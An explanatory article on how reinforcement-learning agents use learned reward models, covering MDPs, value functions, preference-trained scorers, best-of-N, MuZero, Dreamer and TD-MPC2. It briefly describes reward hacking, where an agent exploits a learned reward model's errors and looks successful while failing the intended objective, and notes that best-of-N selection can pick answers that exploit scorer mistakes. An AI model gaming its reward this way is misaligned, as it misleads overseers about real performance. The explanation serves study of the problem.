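# Learned reward models and how reinforcement-learning agents choose actions

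## Reward, value, models and the ways an agent can choose an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns how to act from a reward, a number it receives after each action. Training makes behaviour that led to more reward more likely. Engineers have used it to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, to control robots, and to turn language models that only continue a text into assistants that answer questions.

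Reward can influence an agent's behaviour at different stages. A Go program may predict where each candidate move leads, score the results and play the move with the best score. A walking robot may instead use a network that reward adjusted during training, and that now turns sensor readings into motor commands without forecasting reward. People describe both as "maximising reward", but the phrase means something different in each case, and a mistake about reward affects each machine's behaviour through a different mechanism. Explaining these differences requires a few definitions.

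### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent may face), a set of actions, and two rules. The transition rule $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Murphy (2024) points out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because one can always enlarge the state to include the relevant past. An agent that cannot see the whole state may need memory. In a maze, for example, the same view of a door may appear in several places that call for different actions, so the agent has to remember something about how it got there.

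At step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and receives a number $r_t$, the reward signal. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. A designer may write the rule by hand, as with the score in a video game, or a device in the world may compute the reward. Most textbook treatments put the reward function in the environment, though Murphy also shows an agent that works out its own reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. The mathematics is the same either way, but the location matters once the agent can act on the device that produces the reward signal.

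An agent that cared only about the next reward would never give up a pawn to win a queen. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of rewards from now on, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours rewards that arrive sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. $1-\gamma$ can also be read as the chance that the interaction ends at each step, so an agent with a discount of 0.9 plans as if the interaction will last about ten steps on average.

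All of this concerns the reward the agent receives. The true return is the same kind of sum, computed under the objective the designer had in mind. That objective may differ from the reward the agent receives, and often nobody can write it down. In his well-known "reward hypothesis", Richard Sutton conjectured that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Murphy says that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

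### What an agent can learn

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, describes the agent's behaviour as a function that gives the probability of each action in each state. It may assign all the probability to one action in each state, which makes it a lookup from states to actions, or spread the probability across several actions.

A value function gives the return to expect. There are two common versions:

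$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$V_\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows policy $\pi$. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not $\pi$ would choose it, and then follows $\pi$. Both values depend on the policy, so the same chess position is worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner, because the grandmaster will play better moves from there. The reward rule is the same for both players, such as 1 for a win.

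For the best possible policy the values satisfy a recursive condition, Bellman's equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available afterwards. The equation also supplies a way to learn. In Q-learning the agent keeps an estimate $\hat Q$, and after each real step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ it moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a better-informed one:

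$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a') - \hat Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Repeating the update enough times spreads the effect of a distant reward backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led to it. Researchers often call a learned value function the critic, especially when it helps train a separate policy.

A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from an action. It estimates the transition rule, $\hat p(s' \mid s,a)$, and in many systems the reward as well, $\hat r(s,a)$. Model-based methods use a model, either learned or given, for planning or training. Model-free methods learn a value function or a policy directly from experience. The main argument for using a model is that it can reduce the number of real interactions needed to find a good policy. Model-free methods may need a very large number, and interactions with a robot or a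 patient are expensive.

### Three things called a reward model

The term "reward model" refers to at least three different things, and confusing them leads to mistaken arguments about what agents do with "predicted reward".

One kind of learned reward model predicts a reward that the environment supplies. In a game, for example, the agent receives a score, and a network $\hat r(s,a)$ learns to predict it, typically by minimizing the squared difference between the predicted and received rewards. This network is the part of a world model that predicts reward. Because the environment sets the reward independently of the prediction, the agent can discover the network's errors by taking an action and comparing the two, at least for the actions it tries.

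Reward can also come from a scorer trained on human judgments. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed this as a general way to train agents for tasks that come without a score. A reward model learns from a user's feedback what to achieve, and a reinforcement-learning agent learns how to achieve it. The user doesn't have to rate every interaction or know how to do the task. The approach relies on the paper's stated assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

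The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025) derives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from preferences. Suppose each item $i$ has a hidden strength $e^{r_i}$. The probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is $i$'s share of the two strengths added together, which works out as

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

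If the two scores are equal, the judge is as likely to go one way as the other. A gap of 1 gives the stronger item a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the model, one takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

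averaged over many pairs, where $y_c$ is the answer the judge chose and $y_r$ the one the judge rejected. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The pairs can come from longer rankings: for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, people ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

The formula uses only differences in score. Adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the data also do not determine how scores for different prompts compare. Using a score as a threshold for "good enough" therefore requires calibrating it by some other means.

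In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment fixes the reward. Here, as Lambert puts it, the reward model takes over the environment's role, so an agent in training receives exactly the number the model outputs. Unlike the forecast, this number cannot be wrong as a prediction of the reward signal, because it is the reward signal. It can only be wrong about what people would judge, or would judge on reflection, and no later observation corrects that error unless someone collects more judgments. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses separate symbols for the two, with $r^*$ for the true reward, which is unknown in practice, and $\hat r$ for the learned model, which gives the only access to it.

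The third object is the critic, which some writers loosely call a reward model too. The confusion is understandable because a critic and a scorer for a language model can share the same architecture. Lambert notes that the distinction is even less clear for an outcome reward model, a network that estimates at every word whether the finished answer will be correct. With no discounting and a single reward for correctness at the end, that estimate is close to the value of the text so far. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) introduces reward models as estimates of the reward for an action in a state, then uses the name for networks that give the probability that a step in a chain of reasoning is correct. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) equates the two in its title.

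An outcome reward model still differs from a critic. It rates a finished answer and learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, whose labels stay the same when the policy improves. A critic estimates how much more reward the current policy will earn from a given point. It usually learns from that policy's own attempts, so its training targets change whenever the policy does, and its estimates must change too if they are to stay accurate.

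### Four rules for choosing an action

Planning scores imagined futures. The agent takes a candidate sequence of $d$ actions, runs it through the world model, adds up the predicted rewards and puts a learned value on the state where the imagining stops. It then picks the sequence with the highest total:

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+d-1}} \ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{d-1} \gamma^h\, \hat r(s_{t+h}, a_{t+h}) + \gamma^d\, \hat V(s_{t+d})\right]$$

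The agent carries out only the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. The final term estimates the reward beyond the horizon. Without it, an agent that plans three steps ahead would not account for a disaster at the fourth. When $d=1$, the rule reduces to choosing the action with the largest $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s')]$. A planner uses predicted reward every time it chooses an action.

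With this formula, the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, which can work badly when the world is random. Murphy gives an example with two steps. Going down earns 20 for certain. Going up leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, a second "up" earns 30 and "down" earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Every fixed plan that begins with "up" has an expected reward of 15, so the agent goes down. An agent that takes into account that it will see which state it has reached before its second move would go up and earn 30. Tree-search planners do this by choosing an action separately for each state they might reach, but the tree grows exponentially with depth, and practical systems explore only a sample of it.

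An agent can also skip the imagining and take the action with the highest learned value:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat Q(s,a')$$

This agent has no world model and no separate reward term. Reward shaped its estimates during training, through updates like the Q-learning rule above. When it acts, it uses those estimates, which predict total future reward. In that sense it too acts on the highest predicted reward, though it cannot separate the prediction into immediate and later reward. During learning, such agents usually try some other actions as well, to find out what those are worth. If two actions have estimates of 4.9 and 5.1, a rule that chooses at random one time in ten and otherwise picks the higher estimate takes the better-looking action 95% of the time, while a rule that weights actions by the exponential of their estimates takes it only 55% of the time.

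The rule with the least arithmetic is to sample from a trained policy, $a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$. The network outputs probabilities, and the agent draws an action. Reward enters only in training, most commonly through a policy-gradient update:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to change the parameters $\theta$ to make the action just taken more likely. $\Psi_t$ measures how well things went, often as the return minus the critic's estimate of it. If $\Psi_t$ is positive, the action becomes more probable, and if it is negative, the action becomes less probable. Training a language model this way can involve four large networks: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the original policy to limit drift, and, with the popular algorithm PPO, a critic. After training, the policy can answer users'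 questions without the other three.

Best-of-$N$ puts a reward model back at the moment of choice but leaves the policy alone. The system draws $N$ candidates from a reference policy, that is, a trusted source such as an existing language model, and returns the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} \hat r(x, y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_N \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

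*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes best-of-$N$ sampling as a use of the reward model to rerank answers, not as a training objective. The method needs no further training, and Lambert reports that chatbot companies often use related techniques in their most expensive subscriptions, which use extra computation on each query. Drawing more answers raises the chance of finding a good one. If one answer in ten from the reference policy is excellent, the chance that the candidates include at least one excellent answer is 10% for $N=1$, 65% for $N=10$ and 96% for $N=30$. Whether the system returns an excellent answer then depends on the scorer, and according to the survey, a larger $N$ also makes it easier to find answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes.

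The same scorer can be used either to train a model or to choose among its answers, as the background section of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, explains. Rejection sampling, an intermediate method, generates and scores candidates as best-of-$N$ does, often 10 to 30 per prompt, and then trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring ones. After that, the model produces such answers directly, without the scorer. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that best-of-$N$ and reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model both reweight that model's distribution of answers. Best-of-$N$ repeats the reweighting at every query, while reinforcement learning stores it in the model's parameters.

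Working systems combine these rules. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans in a learned model with the help of a learned policy and value function. Dreamer trains a policy inside a learned model, then uses that policy to choose actions.

### One choice, four ways

Suppose an agent stands at a junction and can go left or right. Its discount factor is 0.9, and it predicts the following.

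| Action | Predicted reward now | Value of the next state | Reward plus discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |
| Right | 0 | 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |

Left has the higher immediate reward. A planner that looks one step ahead also adds the discounted value of the next state, which gives 2.8 for left and 3.6 for right, so it goes right. With the two state values held fixed, it would go left for any discount factor below one half.

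An agent that acts on learned values reaches the same choice with less computation. If Q-learning has converged, $\hat Q$ holds 2.8 for left and 3.6 for right, and the agent only compares these two numbers. It no longer has a record that going left gives an immediate reward of 1.

With best-of-$N$, the result depends on what the scorer measures. Suppose the reference policy proposes left nine times in ten. If the scorer rates each option by reward plus discounted value, the system goes right whenever right is among the candidates, which happens 65% of the time with ten draws. If the scorer rates options by immediate reward alone, the system goes left unless all ten draws are right, which almost never happens.

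The trained policy takes longer to explain because it doesn't compute the sum that favours right when it acts. A simple policy might have a single parameter $\theta$, go right with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, and start at $\theta = 0$, where left and right are equally likely. If the figures in the table are accurate, trips to the left return 2.8 on average and trips to the right return 3.6. The average over both is 3.2, and a critic that has learned this supplies it as the baseline. A trip to the right returns 0.4 more than the baseline on average, and the gradient of $\log \sigma(\theta)$ at zero is 0.5, so the update is $0.4 \times 0.5 = +0.2$ times the step size. A trip to the left returns 0.4 less on average, and the gradient for going left is $-0.5$, so the update is $(-0.4) \times (-0.5)$, which is also $+0.2$ times the step size. Both updates increase $\theta$, so the policy becomes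 more likely to go right whichever way the agent went.

With a step size of 1, the probability of going right climbs from 0.50 to 0.55 after one average update and to about 0.84 after ten. The updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain, but they continue to favor going right. After training, the network almost always goes right at this junction. It need not contain the number 3.6, a forecast of reward, or any representation of what lies down either path. The rewards received in training explain why the policy goes right, but the policy does not look up reward when it chooses an action.

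A planner and a trained policy can respond differently when the environment changes. Suppose a landslide cuts the value of the right-hand path from 4 to 1. A planner whose model includes the landslide recomputes the value of going right as $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, compares it with 2.8 for going left, and goes left at the next visit. If the trained policy's observation at the junction is unchanged, it keeps going right until further training changes its behavior.

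Errors in a reward model can affect a planner immediately and a policy through training. Suppose the predicted reward for left is 1.9 when the true reward is still 1. The planner now computes 3.7 for left against 3.6 and turns left at once. A policy trained on the true rewards is unaffected because it doesn't use the prediction. But if a learned reward model had supplied the faulty 1.9 during training, the returns would have been 3.7 and 3.6, and the same gradient would have pushed the policy slowly to the left. Leaving the reward model out at decision time therefore protects an agent only from errors that arise at that time.

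If every forecast were exact and the reward function captured what the designer wanted, the best choice would be to act on the highest predicted return. But learned forecasts are not exact, and an agent can gain reward under the learned objective while losing it under the intended one. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the agent can look successful when judged by the learned reward. Some decision rules deliberately avoid maximising the predicted score. Quantilisers, for example, draw at random from the better-scored part of a trusted distribution, and other agents act on a supervisor's approval of each step. The question is when an agent should act on the highest predicted reward.

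## How planning and imagined practice turn predicted reward into skill

MuZero and Dreamer both learn to predict reward. MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go by planning at every move. Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and his collaborators, found diamonds in the video game Minecraft after practising inside its learned model.

### MuZero's model

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, but its search needed a perfect simulator of the rules. The simulator determined which position a move led to, which moves were legal there and whether the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator with a network that learns from play. MuZero checks which moves are legal only for the current position on the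 board. Deeper in the search, it can consider illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games.

The model consists of three functions, trained together:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state $s^0$, a block of numbers. For an Atari game, the observations are the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the value. The superscript is the number of imagined steps, so $s^5$ is the hidden state five moves ahead, computed by applying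 $h$ once and $g$ five times.

MuZero's hidden states only have to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy, so they don't need to resemble the board or the screen. Earlier systems that tried to predict whole images used most of their capacity on details that have no bearing on the score.

### The search

MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures one branch at a time. Each node is a hidden state and each edge is an action. An edge stores its visit count $N$, the average return $Q$ found beyond it, the probability $P$ the policy gave it, and the predicted reward. Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, has three stages.

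In the selection stage, the search starts at the current state and repeatedly follows the edge with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

The first term favours actions that have turned out well so far. The second favours actions to which the policy assigns high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$. With so large a $c_2$, the logarithm adds less than 0.05 even after 800 simulations. Because scores in some Atari games reach the hundreds of thousands, MuZero first rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the tree.

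When selection reaches an edge the search has never followed, the expansion stage begins. The search calls the dynamics function once to get the reward and the new hidden state, calls the prediction function once to get that state's policy and value, and adds the new node to the tree. In the backup stage, the search returns along its path. For each edge, it sums the discounted rewards predicted beyond that point and the discounted value of the new node, then includes the total in the edge's average.

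MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then chooses an action based on how often the simulations visited each one. An action collects many visits only if it continues to look good as the search goes deeper, so the visit count is steadier than a single high estimate.

### One search with numbers

We can reuse the junction from the previous section as an example, with its rewards divided by ten. All values then lie between 0 and 1, so we can skip the rescaling step. The discount factor is still 0.9, and the policy network gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each.

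The model predicts that going left brings a reward of 0.1 and leads to a state worth 0.2, while going right brings no reward and leads to a state worth 0.4. The right-hand path reaches a river that can be crossed by a bridge or a ford, and the policy again gives both options equal probability. The bridge brings no reward and leads to a state worth 0.3. The ford brings a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state worth 0.2. The left-hand path and the far side of the ford each have only one available action, which brings no reward and leads to a state worth 0.2. The search obtains each of these predictions only when it expands the corresponding node.

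The backup formula printed in the MuZero paper averages only the rewards that come after an edge. The trace here also includes the edge's own reward, so that $Q$ still means the return from taking an action. Ties go to the option named first.

| Simulation | Path | Return from the junction | Left: visits, average | Right: visits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.280 | 1, 0.280 | 0, none |
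| 2 | Right | 0 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.360 | 1, 0.280 | 1, 0.360 |
| 3 | Right, bridge | 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 0.3 = 0.243 | 1, 0.280 | 2, 0.302 |
| 4 | Left, onward | 0.1 + 0 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.262 | 2, 0.271 | 2, 0.302 |
| 5 | Right, ford | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.612 | 2, 0.271 | 3, 0.405 |
| 6 | Right, ford, onward | 0 + 0.45 + 0 + 0.729 × 0.2 = 0.596 | 2, 0.271 | 4, 0.453 |

In the second simulation, left scores 0.28 plus a bonus of 0.31, for a total of 0.59. Right is untried and has a bonus of 0.625, so the search chooses it. In the third, right leads by 0.80 to 0.72, and the search takes the bridge, which lowers the average for right from 0.36 to 0.30. Left now has fewer visits than right and therefore a larger bonus, so the search returns to it in the fourth simulation. In the fifth, right leads again by 0.72 to 0.69. The bonus for the untried ford exceeds the bridge's total score, so the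 search takes the ford and finds the predicted reward of 0.5.

After six simulations, right has four visits and left has two. A one-step lookahead would also have chosen right, by 0.36 to 0.28, but it would have relied on the network's estimate of 0.4 for the riverbank. That estimate is too low, because crossing by the ford is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68. The search corrected it by looking further ahead, but used only the model's own predictions, so it would still have headed for the ford if the predicted reward of 0.5 had been wrong.

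### Three training targets

MuZero learns from games it has already played. It takes a stored position, runs its model five steps forward along the actions it took in that game, and compares the predictions at each step with three targets.

The policy's training target is the distribution of visits from the search at that moment. In the example, one third of the visits went to left and two thirds to right, whereas the network had proposed an even split. Training moves the network towards the search's proportions, so the next search at the junction starts with a better proposal and can use its simulations to make finer distinctions.

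The value target in Atari combines the next ten rewards that the agent received with the search's estimate $\nu$ of the value of the position after them:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}, \qquad n = 10,\ \gamma = 0.997$$

Here $u$ is the reward the environment actually gave, and it also serves as the target for the predicted reward. The total loss adds up the three errors over all imagined steps, plus a small penalty on large parameters:

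$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}_t^k)\Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad K = 5$$

In Atari the reward is the change in the game's score, while in Go, chess and shogi it is the result, $-1$, 0 or $+1$, which arrives only at the end. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore omit the reward loss for these board games and train the value on the final outcome. So when MuZero plays chess, it guides its search with a forecast of who will win and does not use the separate reward output.

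### MuZero's results and EfficientZero

By the end of training, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go, even though it used less computation per position, and it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi. For each board game, training used 1,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 16 more to train the network.

Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. Across 57 games, MuZero reached a median of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999%, compared with 1,921% and 4,025% for R2D2, the best earlier agent. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, more than ten years of play at normal speed. A second version, which re-ran its searches on games it had already played using newer networks, reached a median of 731% from 200 million frames. Despite its high averages, MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored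 4,753. Points in that game come only after a long series of correct moves, so an agent rarely receives the rewards that a reward predictor needs to learn from.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that learned each game from about two hours of play. On a standard set of 26 games, it scored a mean of 190% and a median of 116% relative to human players, and it beat the human score in 14 games. DQN, the agent that had made deep reinforcement learning famous on Atari, needed 500 times as much data to reach a mean of 220% and a median of 96%. The reward was again the game score. EfficientZero reset levels early to see more varied situations, which makes its results harder to compare with those of other agents of the time. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the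 force on a joint.

### Dreamer's imagined practice

Dreamer makes the same general kind of prediction but uses it at a different time. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third generation, DreamerV3, which has a world model, an actor (its policy) and a critic.

The world model summarises the agent's situation with a recurrent state $h_t$, which carries a memory of what has happened, and a code $z_t$, which compresses the current observation. While the agent interacts with the real environment, an encoder computes $z_t$ from the memory and the image. A second network, the dynamics predictor, estimates $z_t$ from the memory alone. Once those estimates are good, the model can run without images. It takes an action, updates the memory, predicts the next code and repeats these steps. Two more predictors use $h_t$ and $z_t$, one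 to predict the reward and the other to predict the probability that the episode continues.

Training fits all of these to stored experience. The model learns to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continued, while another loss trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder's code. MuZero, by contrast, does not learn to reconstruct images. Performance fell far more when Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction signal from shaping the model's internal representations than when they stopped the reward and value signals from doing so. Most of what Dreamer's model learns about a world therefore comes from observations and would be useful for other rewards too.

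DreamerV3 uses the same settings for every task, even though rewards vary enormously in size. Its reward predictor and critic therefore output probabilities over a set of exponentially spaced values and take the average. Both start by predicting zero because, with random starting weights, they sometimes predicted large rewards that did not exist, which delayed learning.

The actor and critic then practise on imagined sequences. Dreamer takes a state from stored experience and rolls the world model forward for 15 steps, with the actor choosing the actions. The reward predictor labels every step, and the critic estimates what lies beyond the last one. Working backwards from the end, Dreamer computes a return for each imagined state. Written with the value of the next state, and as long as the episode continues, this is

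$$R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.95$$

The return mixes the critic's estimate for the next state with the return from the rest of the imagined sequence, giving most of the weight to the latter. The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor learns from them through the policy-gradient update described earlier, with the critic's estimate as the baseline. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying different actions.

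In the junction example, suppose the critic values the junction at 0.32 and the riverbank at 0.4, and the actor imagines going right and crossing by the ford. The return at the riverbank is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68. The return at the junction is 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.68) ≈ 0.60, which is 0.28 above the critic's estimate, so going right becomes more likely. An imagined trip to the left returns 0.26, which is 0.06 below the estimate, so going left becomes a little less likely.

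Going right and taking the bridge returns only 0.25, so imagining this sequence makes the actor slightly less likely to choose either action. But the actor also becomes more likely to take the ford, so more of its imagined trips to the right end well. After enough practice, the actor goes right and takes the ford.

When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor without looking ahead. It still runs the encoder and the memory, because the actor needs their representation of the current state, but it doesn't use the reward predictor or the critic. MuZero uses its predictions of reward and value at every move, whereas Dreamer's predicted reward affects behaviour only through the training of the actor. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as amortising planning, because the agent does the imagining during training and can then act quickly.

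### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3 used a single configuration to outperform specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots. The environment supplied the reward in each task. Its best-known result comes from Minecraft, which randomly generates a new world for each game. Finding a diamond takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and requires a sequence of tools, each made with the help of the one before.

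DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without human demonstrations or a specially designed curriculum, which no earlier agent had done. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, presented the final version. The agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs. Each run took about nine days on one GPU.

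People still helped the agent a good deal through the design of the reward. The agent received $+1$ the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, from a log and a plank through a furnace and an iron pickaxe to the diamond, so eleven of the twelve rewards were for intermediate steps. It also lost 0.01 for each heart of health lost and gained 0.01 for each heart restored. The environment simplified crafting to single commands and made blocks easier to break.

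The agent also did not find diamonds reliably. At the end of training, it obtained one in 0.4% of episodes, or one episode in 250. That rate is a better guide to what the agent can do in a given episode than the fact that every training run found a diamond. Its average return was 9.1, against 7.1 for the best of the three other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues ran, none of which ever found a diamond.

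### Learning from recorded play

DreamerV3 could test its predictions by playing, but a partly trained robot that does the same may break something. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in Minecraft using only recordings. The recordings covered 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors and included their mouse and keyboard actions and a log of game events.

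Training had three phases. In the first, a large video model learned to predict what players would see next, given their actions. The second phase added two small networks to it, one to predict the contractors' actions and one to predict reward. Neither the video nor the players supplied a reward, so the researchers built one from the event log. They defined 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item, and marked the moment in each recording when a player completed one. The reward network learned to recognise those moments for whichever task it was given.

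In the third phase, the policy practises inside the frozen video model, and the reward network scores it. Only the policy and a value network change. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the difference between an imagined return and the expected return, so the $+0.28$ and the $-0.06$ at the junction would carry equal weight. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the policy that imitated the contractors.

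Two design choices help keep the video model from predicting success too readily. Half of the training mixture consisted of recordings in which a task is accomplished. The researchers used these to train the policy but not the video model, because a model trained mostly on successes tends to overpredict them. They also blocked the video model's access to the agent's task, so its predictions could depend on the agent's actions but not directly on the task.

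The agent then played 1,000 episodes of the real game, each 60 minutes long. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and each item up to the stone pickaxe in more than 90%. No previous agent trained only on recordings had found diamonds. A policy built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. VPT, an earlier imitation agent from OpenAI, had about 100 times as much data but rarely obtained anything more advanced than sticks.

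Dreamer 4's 0.7% and DreamerV3's 0.4% aren't directly comparable because the two agents had different tasks. Dreamer 4 had episodes twice as long, used the game's ordinary mouse-and-keyboard interface, and followed a fixed sequence of prompts specifying which item to pursue next. People supplied the order of the steps for both agents, as part of the reward in DreamerV3 and partly through the prompts in Dreamer 4.

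The researchers tested the video model separately by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model they tried. The new model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes changed without cause. Murphy notes that sampling from it is slower than from earlier Dreamer models, which matters because practice in imagination requires many samples.

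### Planning for continuous movement

A tree search needs a list of moves to choose from, but a robot with 20 motors has no such list because it can set each motor to any force within a range. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) designed TD-MPC2 for such problems. To plan each step, it draws a batch of random action sequences around a current best guess, runs each through its model, and scores it by predicted rewards plus a final value, like the planner in the previous section. It then shifts the guess towards the sequences that scored well, narrows or widens the spread to match, and repeats. After a fixed number of rounds it acts, and at the next step it starts from the plan it already has.

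Like MuZero's, the model predicts hidden states, rewards and values without reconstructing images. A policy network also contributes some of the candidate sequences. To counteract a tendency to overestimate values, Hansen and colleagues train five value networks and compute training targets using the lower estimate from two picked at random.

TD-MPC2 learned 104 simulated control tasks using the same settings for all of them, and on the whole it outperformed both DreamerV3 and a leading model-free method. The tasks include controlling a simulated dog with 38 controls, on which the other two methods tended to become numerically unstable. A single network with 317 million parameters also learned 80 tasks across different bodies. The benchmarks supplied a reward function for each task, so these results apply to simulated tasks for which someone has already defined success.

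### World models in 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but notes that robustness, reliable deployment and transfer between tasks remain open problems. *Second Thoughts* (2026) cites R2-Dreamer, a 2026 variant of Dreamer that has no image decoder, although DreamerV3 depended heavily on reconstruction.

Much of the new work is on robots and starts from large video models. Nvidia's DreamDojo learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video of people before its makers adapted it to particular robots, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. It takes motor commands and generates the video that should follow, at 10 frames per second for more than a minute at a stretch. Researchers can use it to plan or to test a policy. Other researchers train robot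 policies inside such models by reinforcement learning, as Dreamer does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites two 2026 methods of this kind, WMPO and WoVR, both for robot policies that take language instructions.

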